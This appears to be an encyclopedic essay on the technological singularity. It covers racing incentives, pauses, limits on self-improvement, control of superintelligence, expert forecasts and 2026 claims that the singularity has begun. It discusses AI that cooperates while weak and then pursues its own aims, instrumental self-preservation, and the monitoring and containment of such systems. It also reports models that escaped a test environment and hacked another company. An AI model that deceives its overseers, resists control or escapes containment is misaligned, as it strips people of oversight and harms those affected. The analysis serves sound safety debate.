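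The argument that technological progress depends on human choices is a good answer to Kurzweil's law, because AI systems improve only when people pay for chips and choose what to build. It is a weaker answer to Vinge, whose argument already takes human choices into account. Even if every laboratory is free to stop, all of them may carry on because each expects the others to.

The strength of that pressure depends on how dangerous the competitors think winning would be. Suppose a country values a joint pause at P, winning the race at a larger amount W, and a disaster at zero. If winning leads to disaster with probability p, racing against a rival that has paused is worth (1 − p)W on average. The country does better to pause too whenever p is above 1 − P/W. If winning is worth twice as much as a joint pause, pausing is better only if the country thinks disaster is more likely than not. If winning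 is worth only 10 percent more, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough.

In the case Vinge describes, where all governments are in deadly fear, p is high and none of them should want to win. They would race only if they couldn't tell whether the others had stopped. His conclusion therefore depends on governments being unable to check on one another, an assumption he did not argue for.

### Joy's call to give up some research

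Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article for *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and a large organisation, so only governments could build one. Joy feared that people would need little more than knowledge to use the newer technologies, and that the products could copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to do such work.

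Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that halting whole fields would mean telling millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. He also thought it would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. But he accepted limits on particular dangerous designs, so he was less of a determinist about policy than his law suggests.

Eden makes the same prediction about AI. A ban would leave independent programmers and private laboratories experimenting with nobody watching, which he considers worse than open research. The law professor John McGinnis, in *Accelerating AI* (2010), judged prohibitions "certain to be ineffective" given the technology and politics of the time, because AI has so many harmless uses and is easy to hide. He expected the oath to fail as well, since governments can pressure scientists, profits can tempt them, and many don't share Joy's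 fears. He preferred to speed up the safer kinds of AI.

The usual counterexample is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Eden reports that all scientists observed the moratorium and that the measures worked.

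Asilomar shows that researchers can hold back from promising work without police enforcement. It is weaker evidence that they could hold back from AI. The pause lasted months, covered a few types of experiment, and came before a biotechnology industry existed. In the United States, the government agency that paid for much of the research then made the rules a condition of its grants. AI companies pay for their own research and would give up a lead over competitors by pausing. Eden also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found that the biologists faced "overwhelmingly immediate" risks while human-level AI still seemed at least fifteen years away, though that difference has since shrunk.

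The prediction that a ban would drive AI research underground has held up less well than the other arguments against one. McGinnis and Eden imagined work that a small group could do in secret, but the leading systems now come from companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. These data centres are hard to hide and depend on chips that few factories can make, so a ban on the largest training runs would be easier to enforce than Joy's critics assumed.

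A ban on large training runs would become harder to enforce over time. If training methods kept improving at the pace measured up to 2023, then after five years an equally good language model would need less than a hundredth of the computing power. An enforcer would then have to monitor much smaller sites or stop the research that makes training more efficient. A ban could cause a delay of several years, but a permanent one would need ever closer inspection.

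### Limits on self-improvement

Regulators could also limit the self-improvement feedback loop without restricting other AI work. Ord gives several reasons to consider this. Self-improvement would probably speed up the development of dangerous capabilities more than it sped up safety research or public deliberation. One system with bad aims could pass them on to all its successors. Bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also end up far ahead.

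Ord lists five possible restrictions, which could come from legislation, industry practice or a company's own policy. He doesn't assess how anyone would enforce them, but their requirements differ.

| Restriction | What enforcing it would require |
|---|---|
| Careful monitoring | Access to a company's internal systems and records |
| Meaningful human control | A way to tell real decisions from routine approval |
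| A speed limit on capability gains per month | A measure of capability that everyone accepts |
| Pauses at set capability levels | Agreed tests, and a way to check that rivals have paused too |
| Bans on certain approaches | A clear definition, and the ability to recognise the approach in private code |

The speed limit currently looks the hardest to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on the method used, so a company accused of breaking a limit could choose a method that showed it had complied.

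A pause is easier to observe. Ord's theorem implies that a fixed minimum time between generations would also rule out a mathematical singularity, though it would still allow very fast growth.

How well a restriction on AI works depends as much on who imposes it as on what it restricts. A company's own policy binds only that company, which can drop it when a competitor catches up. An industry standard works only if every leading laboratory adopts it, and a national law applies only within that country.

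The 2025 paper *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes limits on things that operators already measure. It would cap electric power, limit how fast data moves through a system, and require the system to pass tests before development continues. The paper claims a mathematical guarantee that such controls can prevent runaway growth.

The guarantee comes from an upper bound on the rate of improvement:

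İ ≤ Φ(I) × φ

Here I is capability and İ is how fast it grows. φ is the maximum useful work the hardware can do each second, given its power, cooling, memory and data connections. It includes a fixed maximum gain in capability per bit processed. Φ(I) is how much existing capability multiplies the effect of that work. If φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I, capability can't become infinite in finite time.

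Whether a singularity can occur depends more on the condition on Φ than on the power cap. Suppose Φ equals I², so that doubling capability quadruples the pace of improvement. If φ is constant, capability reaches infinity after 1/(φ × I₀) years, where I₀ is its starting level. Halving the power delays a singularity, for example from four years away to eight, but doesn't prevent it. If Φ equals I, there is no singularity with or without a strict cap, although capability can still grow exponentially at a rate that depends on the cap.

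The proof shows that limited hardware rules out runaway growth when the feedback is weak. Whether the feedback is weak is the disputed question about returns to research, and limiting power doesn't settle it. Lower power caps would slow growth whether the feedback is weak or strong, which may be the better argument for them.

The paper assumes that the readings are audited and that operators act on them, including through automatic shutdown when a reading crosses a threshold. These assumptions are reasonable for one cooperative company, but they hardly apply to a rival abroad that refuses to install the meters. The caps therefore need the same international agreement as a ban.

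### Good's docile machine

Directing the machines may be harder than restraining their builders. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing considered the problem. Turing thought that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, humanity should feel "greatly humbled".

Eight years later, Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion could bring utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 remark about the last invention included a condition that people often omit when they quote him, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the next sentence, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces,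 he found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

Good's condition implies that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. The condition is circular if they have to take the machine's advice on trust, because a machine that can be trusted to give this advice is already largely under control. The condition is more useful if people can check the advice themselves, as they can check a proof without trusting whoever found it.

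Good opened the same paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But in biographical notes he wrote in 1998, which Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. His pessimism came from Vinge's argument about the race, not from any new discovery about machines.

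### Bostrom's and Yampolskiy's pessimism

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives three connected reasons to think that a superintelligent machine would be hard to direct. Almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so such a machine need not share people's goals. Machines with very different goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. And a machine might cooperate while weak because cooperation served its goal, so good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence of its later behaviour.

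According to this argument, a machine could endanger people without any malice toward them. Eden compares the danger to people destroying an anthill on the route of a new motorway. In Bostrom's example, well-meaning programmers give a machine the goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom's first claim is only about what is possible, and developers don't pick goals at random. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and usually grasp what an instruction means, so they are unlikely to misunderstand a request for paperclips in that way. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. The point about early tests is the hardest to answer, because it weakens the evidence developers would normally rely on. That evidence still has some value, since researchers can also study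 how a system works inside, though they can't yet reliably identify its aims.

Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), goes further and argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligent system. His example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop shows how better judgement adds safety but reduces direct control. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with more judgement waits for a safe place. A still more capable one infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. At the other extreme, the car acts without orders and takes its owner to the gym because it has decided that exercise would be good for them.

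The example shows that "under control" has no single meaning, and that the most obedient machine isn't the safest. But most passengers would be happy with the second car, so not every point on the scale is shown to be unacceptable. Yampolskiy also argues that a machine ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This paradox proves only that no machine can follow every sentence that looks like an order, and soldiers and civil servants can't either. He argues more persuasively that the burden of proof lies with people who propose to build a superintelligent machine, since nobody has shown that the problem of controlling one can be solved.

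Even if a method of control worked, people would still have to decide whose wishes the machine should serve. Eden notes that some people think morality requires an equal distribution of wealth, while others want a global caliphate. He adds that every developer would have to adopt the method, and that companies and authoritarian governments might loosen it to gain an advantage. Vinge had similarly argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. That holds only where safety makes a machine less useful, and customers also pay for machines that are reliable and follow instructions.

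### What computability theory rules out

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to show that perfect safety checks are also impossible.

Suppose a checker could always decide whether running a program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, for similar reasons, no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

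The proof is correct, but safety doesn't require a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. A checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and people could refuse to run anything without a "safe" verdict. It could reject the program in the proof immediately because that program contains a harmful step, even if the machine would never reach it. Such a cautious checker would also reject many harmless programs.

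Engineers already work this way with software they design to be checked. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. They wrote its roughly 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind. Turing's theorem did not prevent this, because they needed a proof for only one program.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) apply the idea to advanced AI in *Provably safe systems*. A short, simple program can check a proof even if finding it took great intelligence. A powerful AI system could write software and a proof that the software is safe, and people could verify the proof without trusting the system. This removes some of the circularity in Good's condition, because people don't need the machine to be honest if they can check its advice.

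People can prove that a system meets a requirement only if they can define that requirement exactly. A proof about seL4 refers to an exact specification, but nobody has an exact specification of "does not harm people". Such proofs are also poorly suited to today's leading AI systems, because developers train these huge neural networks on data instead of designing each part for a purpose. These practical problems are more serious obstacles to control than the computability result, and unlike that result, they could shrink with further research.

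### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think control is feasible even if AI becomes very capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world. A highly capable system with no access to money, machinery or other computers has little power. People decide how much access to give it, so they don't automatically lose control as it becomes more capable.

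They also expect businesses to want control for their own reasons. In self-driving cars, the company with the strongest safety record expanded while less careful competitors dropped out. This incentive works when failures are public and the company responsible pays for them, as with a crash on a city street. A mistake by an AI system doing research inside its developer's laboratory may stay hidden and cost the developer nothing, and competition encourages the developer to give such a system wide access.

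In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to quantify a similar view. He argues that intelligence has little effect without relevant knowledge and permission to act, so regulators should limit those two. In his simulations, agents make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best hypothesis available, but every test takes the same time no matter which agent chose it.

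An agent that deliberately picks the best option nine times in ten can then be at most nine times as fast as one that does so one time in ten. With digital experiments, an agent that always picked the best option needed 9.4 units of time. It needed 902 units when each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments. In the digital setting, making ten steps wait for a slow authorisation cut the stronger agent's speed advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

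The ninefold ceiling follows from the model's assumptions. Intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis, so a cleverer agent can't invent a quicker test or learn more from each result. The finding about authorisation is more useful, because it shows why a fixed delay has the largest effect on an agent that wastes little time on anything else. But it depends on the authorisation working, which is one of the things pessimists doubt.

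Luuk accepts that protection is weakest where all the work is digital. Much research on AI software is digital, though large experiments still have to wait for chips. The distinction between capability and power is therefore a good reason to think people could keep a capable system out of power stations or banks, but a weaker reason to think they could supervise its work on its own successor.

### Evidence from late 2026

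Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR assessed the claim in October, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims.

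METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the reassurance lasts only until they improve, and METR's other assessment that month found that their progress was speeding up. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better monitoring and tighter permissions are what they recommend. The review doesn't show that these measures can't work, but it does show that one of the leading companies had not yet demonstrated that they were enough.

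On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. This is weaker evidence than METR's review, because outsiders can't examine the tests and employees who talk to reporters may be unusually worried.

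OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. If they do, competitive pressure is easier to resist than Vinge thought, at least while the two companies are ahead of most rivals.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not stop self-improvement, since an internal model can still help design the next one. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

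## What do experts believe, and how good is their record?

AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Their forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. For example, recent progress in mathematics came decades earlier than they expected.

### What surveys have found

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. Each answered a random selection of the questions, and 232 answered one about an intelligence explosion. Those 232 read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could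 make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

When researchers were asked how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct", 12 percent said quite likely, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. About half gave it at least an even chance, but more than twice as many chose the lowest category as the highest. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so a researcher could agree with the argument and still expect no such acceleration for a century. A tenfold speed-up in progress is also closer to the short burst that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend than to the extreme explosion that Thorstad argues against.

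The same team repeated the survey in 2022 and in October 2023. The 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the full results. An earlier version (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists how many people answered the explosion question each time.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the explosion question | 232 | 386 | 299 |
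| Median chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third surveys. In the third, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than in the second, but their median view of the explosion argument stayed the same.

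### How wording changes the answers

The last two rows of the table describe nearly the same event, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet in 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering about all occupations, which may have made full automation seem harder.

A smaller change to the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which they thought machines had a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. The 50 percent chance came 17 years out with the first version and 34 years out with the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team averaged them, and the published date of 2047 depends partly on that decision.

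The results on an intelligence explosion also depend on which question a writer quotes. The median researcher gave the argument for an explosion about an even chance of being right, but gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after it first outperformed them at every task. These answers are compatible because the questions cover different periods and outcomes. But a writer could truthfully report either that researchers are evenly split on the intelligence explosion or that they consider it improbable.

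Survey organisers can also misreport the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would be reported as giving rapid progress a 25 percent chance.

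### Who answers

Most researchers invited to these surveys did not reply. If half of those who responded in 2016 gave the explosion argument at least an even chance, but only 30 percent of the others would have done so, the figure for everyone invited would be about 34 percent.

A reader of Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected such a bias, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The team tried to prevent this by leaving the topic out of the invitations and, in 2023, by paying people to take part. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Senior researchers were less likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations took part 69 percent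 as often as the average. In 2016, though, neither seniority nor citations predicted when a researcher expected machines to outperform people.

Where respondents had studied as undergraduates mattered much more. In 2016, those with degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably knew the same research, so technical knowledge alone can't explain the gap.

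Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, although 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

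These proportions are a poor guide to the whole profession because the interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The disagreement between company researchers and academics is more informative. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

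Each group had an explanation for the other's views. One company researcher said insiders had seen the objections of two and four years earlier prove false. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. An academic said raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another participant mentioned fear of losing funding. If both accounts are right, agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group attracts or rewards people with its usual opinion.

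### Predictions that have come due

The best-known forecasters of the singularity gave dates, and some of those dates have passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer as powerful as a human brain | By 2010 | Right, on his estimate of the brain |
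| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Not shown; his outer limit is 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | As much computing power as a human brain for $1,000 | About 2023 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Open |

Moravec's case shows that a correct hardware forecast isn't enough to predict human-level AI. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of ten trillion calculations a second, and a Japanese supercomputer passed that speed in 2002. No human-level AI followed, because nobody knew how to program one.

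Kurzweil's forecasts may fail in the opposite way. He estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. A leading graphics card of the time cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second, about 1/250 of his figure. It fell well short even on the simplified arithmetic that AI uses. Yet his 2029 date for human-level AI once looked extreme and is now later than some professional forecasts. If that date turns out to be right, it will be weak evidence for his method, since the hardware did not arrive on his schedule.

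Researchers who made less dramatic forecasts were sometimes further off. In 2016 they expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, but it took nine. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, more than any human entrant. In 2023 researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later. Alpöge guided the early work, but that falls far short of explaining a 24-year error.

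The same people were too optimistic about some physical tasks. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, which did not happen. By 2022 and 2023 researchers had moved most of the 2016 forecasts for particular tasks to later dates. Their forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so making them all earlier would not correct the errors.

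### Eighteen months of forecasts

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July.

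Todd expected faster progress than most, but his forecast was still too low. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September.

In another example, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a panel predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute notes that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The experts did underestimate progress, but with only 15 problems, solving a few more can raise the score a lot.

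Company leaders' more accurate forecasts over 18 months are weak evidence for their predictions about the next 20 years. Nearly all the forecasts Todd scored depended on how fast AI would improve, so someone who expected rapid progress would have done well on many of them at once. The forecasts are therefore closer to one test than to dozens. Anyone who is always optimistic will also look skilful during a boom. In 2015 Elon Musk expected fully self-driving cars in about two years, but they took far longer.

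The period was also short compared with what a long-range forecast must cover. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, as it has in METR's data since 2023, then 18 months contains about four doublings. A forecast for 2045 based on the same trend would require more than fifty. Even a much longer record would not guarantee accuracy, since von Foerster's population formula stayed fairly accurate for almost four decades and then failed completely.

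*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI checked the results and found that people who expected AI to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Accuracy in predicting the next year's benchmark scores therefore did not show which group had the better long-term view.

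Todd's results count more against confident claims that little will happen soon. A forecaster whose estimates for 2026 had already been passed in 2025 should probably expect faster progress for the next year or two and be less certain about everything after that.

### Changes of mind and continued doubt

Douglas Hofstadter, who had objected to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee" in the curve, is among the most prominent sceptics to change his mind. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program made only for chess would ever beat every human. He thought a program that could do so would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

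In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said he had always thought machines could in principle rival people, but that the goal seemed too distant to worry about. Then computers beat the best Go players, became good at translation, and began to answer difficult questions in ordinary language. He was most surprised that this ability came from networks in which signals travel in only one direction, because his own theory of the mind gives loops a central role. He found the collapse of his beliefs traumatic and feared that machines would soon eclipse humanity.

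His reasons deserve attention because he had made specific predictions that failed. They may be less damaging to his theory than he thought, since a language model reads each word it has written before choosing the next, which is a kind of loop. Like the failure of his chess prediction, they show that machines can do difficult things without the structure he considered necessary, but they don't show that machines can keep improving themselves.

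Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

The surge in mathematics is a good reason to stop assuming that original research is beyond machines. It is less clear how far this applies to AI development, because testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of expensive chips.

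Ege Erdil, who wrote the study of explosive growth with Besiroglu, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Epoch AI had previously described Erdil as arguing for timelines of several decades and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as arguing for shorter ones. They disagree partly about the extent to which high benchmark scores lead to wider change.

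Someone with these views takes the idea seriously. A one-in-five chance within about two years is very high for an event this large, and 2040 is five years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Full automation might not lead to a singularity, but the gap between the forecasts of a leading sceptic and a leading enthusiast is now smaller than the gap that wording alone produced in the 2023 survey.

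### Has the singularity begun?

In 2026, several technology executives said that the singularity was already under way. On a podcast released on 25 July, Sam Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News reported that the remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Altman called progress gradual and said that scientists had become two to three times as productive, according to *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

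The same report says that Musk had made a similar declaration three days earlier, in response to a list of recent events that included the hack, the discovery of many unknown software vulnerabilities, and AI's solutions to mathematical problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old question in algebra. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said more mildly that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

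Jack Clark made the most detailed case, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He cited AI's work on famous mathematical problems, viruses researchers designed with AI, drugs in clinical trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

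Whether these claims are true depends on which of the word's three meanings is used. If it means accelerating change, they are at least partly right. Progress has clearly accelerated in mathematics, and probably in AI itself. Clark's claim about science as a whole has less support, because a list of impressive results doesn't measure the rate of progress. METR's much lower estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also suggests that ten times as much code does not mean ten times as much research. The economic figures show no comparable acceleration.

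The evidence for an intelligence explosion is much weaker. AI now helps to build better AI, so the loop Good described partly exists, but none of the events on these lists shows that it is running away. In *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, Mullick (2026) reports in general terms critics' reply that AI systems still depend on people to set goals, build infrastructure and evaluate results. This is a strong objection to the claim that an explosion is running by itself, but it doesn't address the claim that progress has sped up.

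In Vinge's sense, the singularity begins when minds greater than ours make the future unpredictable. Clark quoted Vinge's prediction that progress will be much faster "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's own examples show systems that outperform people at some kinds of work, mostly alongside human researchers, which doesn't establish that such intelligence is driving progress. Altman expects the singularity to be "hugely positive", and Clark told his audience to prepare for faster science and great wealth. Neither could say that with confidence if the future were unpredictable in Vinge's sense. The poor forecasts that Todd scored don't show that the future is unpredictable, since some people came close.

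Looser definitions make the claim easier to defend. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* describes the singularity as the moment when AI gets better results than humans can, which happened in chess in 1997.

A shared definition of the singularity helps, but it doesn't always settle whether one has begun. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reported that two South African experts accepted the same test but disagreed about whether AI had passed it. If a test refers to self-improvement or loss of control, people must still decide how much of either is enough.

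### Opinions from people with a stake

Altman and Clark both help run companies that benefit when investors and customers believe AI is about to transform the world. When Altman made his declaration, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Clark deserves credit for telling his readers that he was both describing AI's progress and helping to cause it, but he still has a conflict of interest.

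One way to weigh such a statement is to compare how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. To take invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a singularity has begun. An executive would announce it with a probability of 90 percent if it had begun and 60 percent if it had not. The announcement should then raise the listener's estimate only to about 27 percent. If a disinterested expert would make the same announcement with a probability of 60 percent if it were true and 10 percent if it were false, the estimate should rise to 60 percent. An announcement that the speaker would probably make either way therefore carries little information, even when the speaker is sincere.

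A financial stake doesn't make a claim false. The executive's announcement still raised the estimate slightly, and the fact that the speaker could profit is not enough reason to lower it. Company leaders came closer than superforecasters in Todd's scoring, so a reader who had ignored everyone with a financial interest would have been more wrong about the past 18 months. Company leaders also see results that outsiders can't. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves, which would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders know.

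Financial interests don't all favor the same conclusion. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation about an invented concept. Academics who doubt an intelligence explosion may have reputations and grants to protect.

Evidence from an interested party is strongest when someone else can check it. Anthropic profits from the fame of its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians outside the company checked the proof on their own computers and it passed. Nobody outside the company can check its figures on how much AI speeds up its research, because they are redacted.

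## How has the controversy shaped the debate?

Critics of the singularity have often focused on its believers instead of growth rates, accusing them of reinventing religion and of drawing money and attention away from more urgent problems. Researchers who wanted universities and donors to take them seriously responded partly by dropping the word "singularity", though they kept most of the idea.

### Is belief in the singularity a faith?

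The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", a comparison that Lanier later took up. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross adapted the phrase for the title of their 2012 novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The British philosopher John Gray argued more seriously in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) that Kurzweil was a successor to the Victorian spiritualists and early Soviet thinkers who had hoped that science would defeat death.

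In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the belief that people will upload their minds into machines back to Jewish and Christian expectations about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson list ancient texts, including the Book of Revelation, whose structure Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed.

Supporters made many claims that such critics could use. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the singularity would reverse ageing, end hunger and eventually make even death "a soluble problem". Thorstad recounts that the young Yudkowsky founded an institute to hasten the singularity and declared in 2001 that reaching it as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life".

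Two chapters in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* developed the comparison into an argument. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the hope that future minds will bring people back as immortal software. She doubted that a backup would be the same person, since it has no better claim than any other backup that might be made. She also thought that fear of death helps explain the hope's appeal. But she accepted that none of this shows the singularity hypothesis is false. Her arguments count against the promise of immortality, which is not part of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

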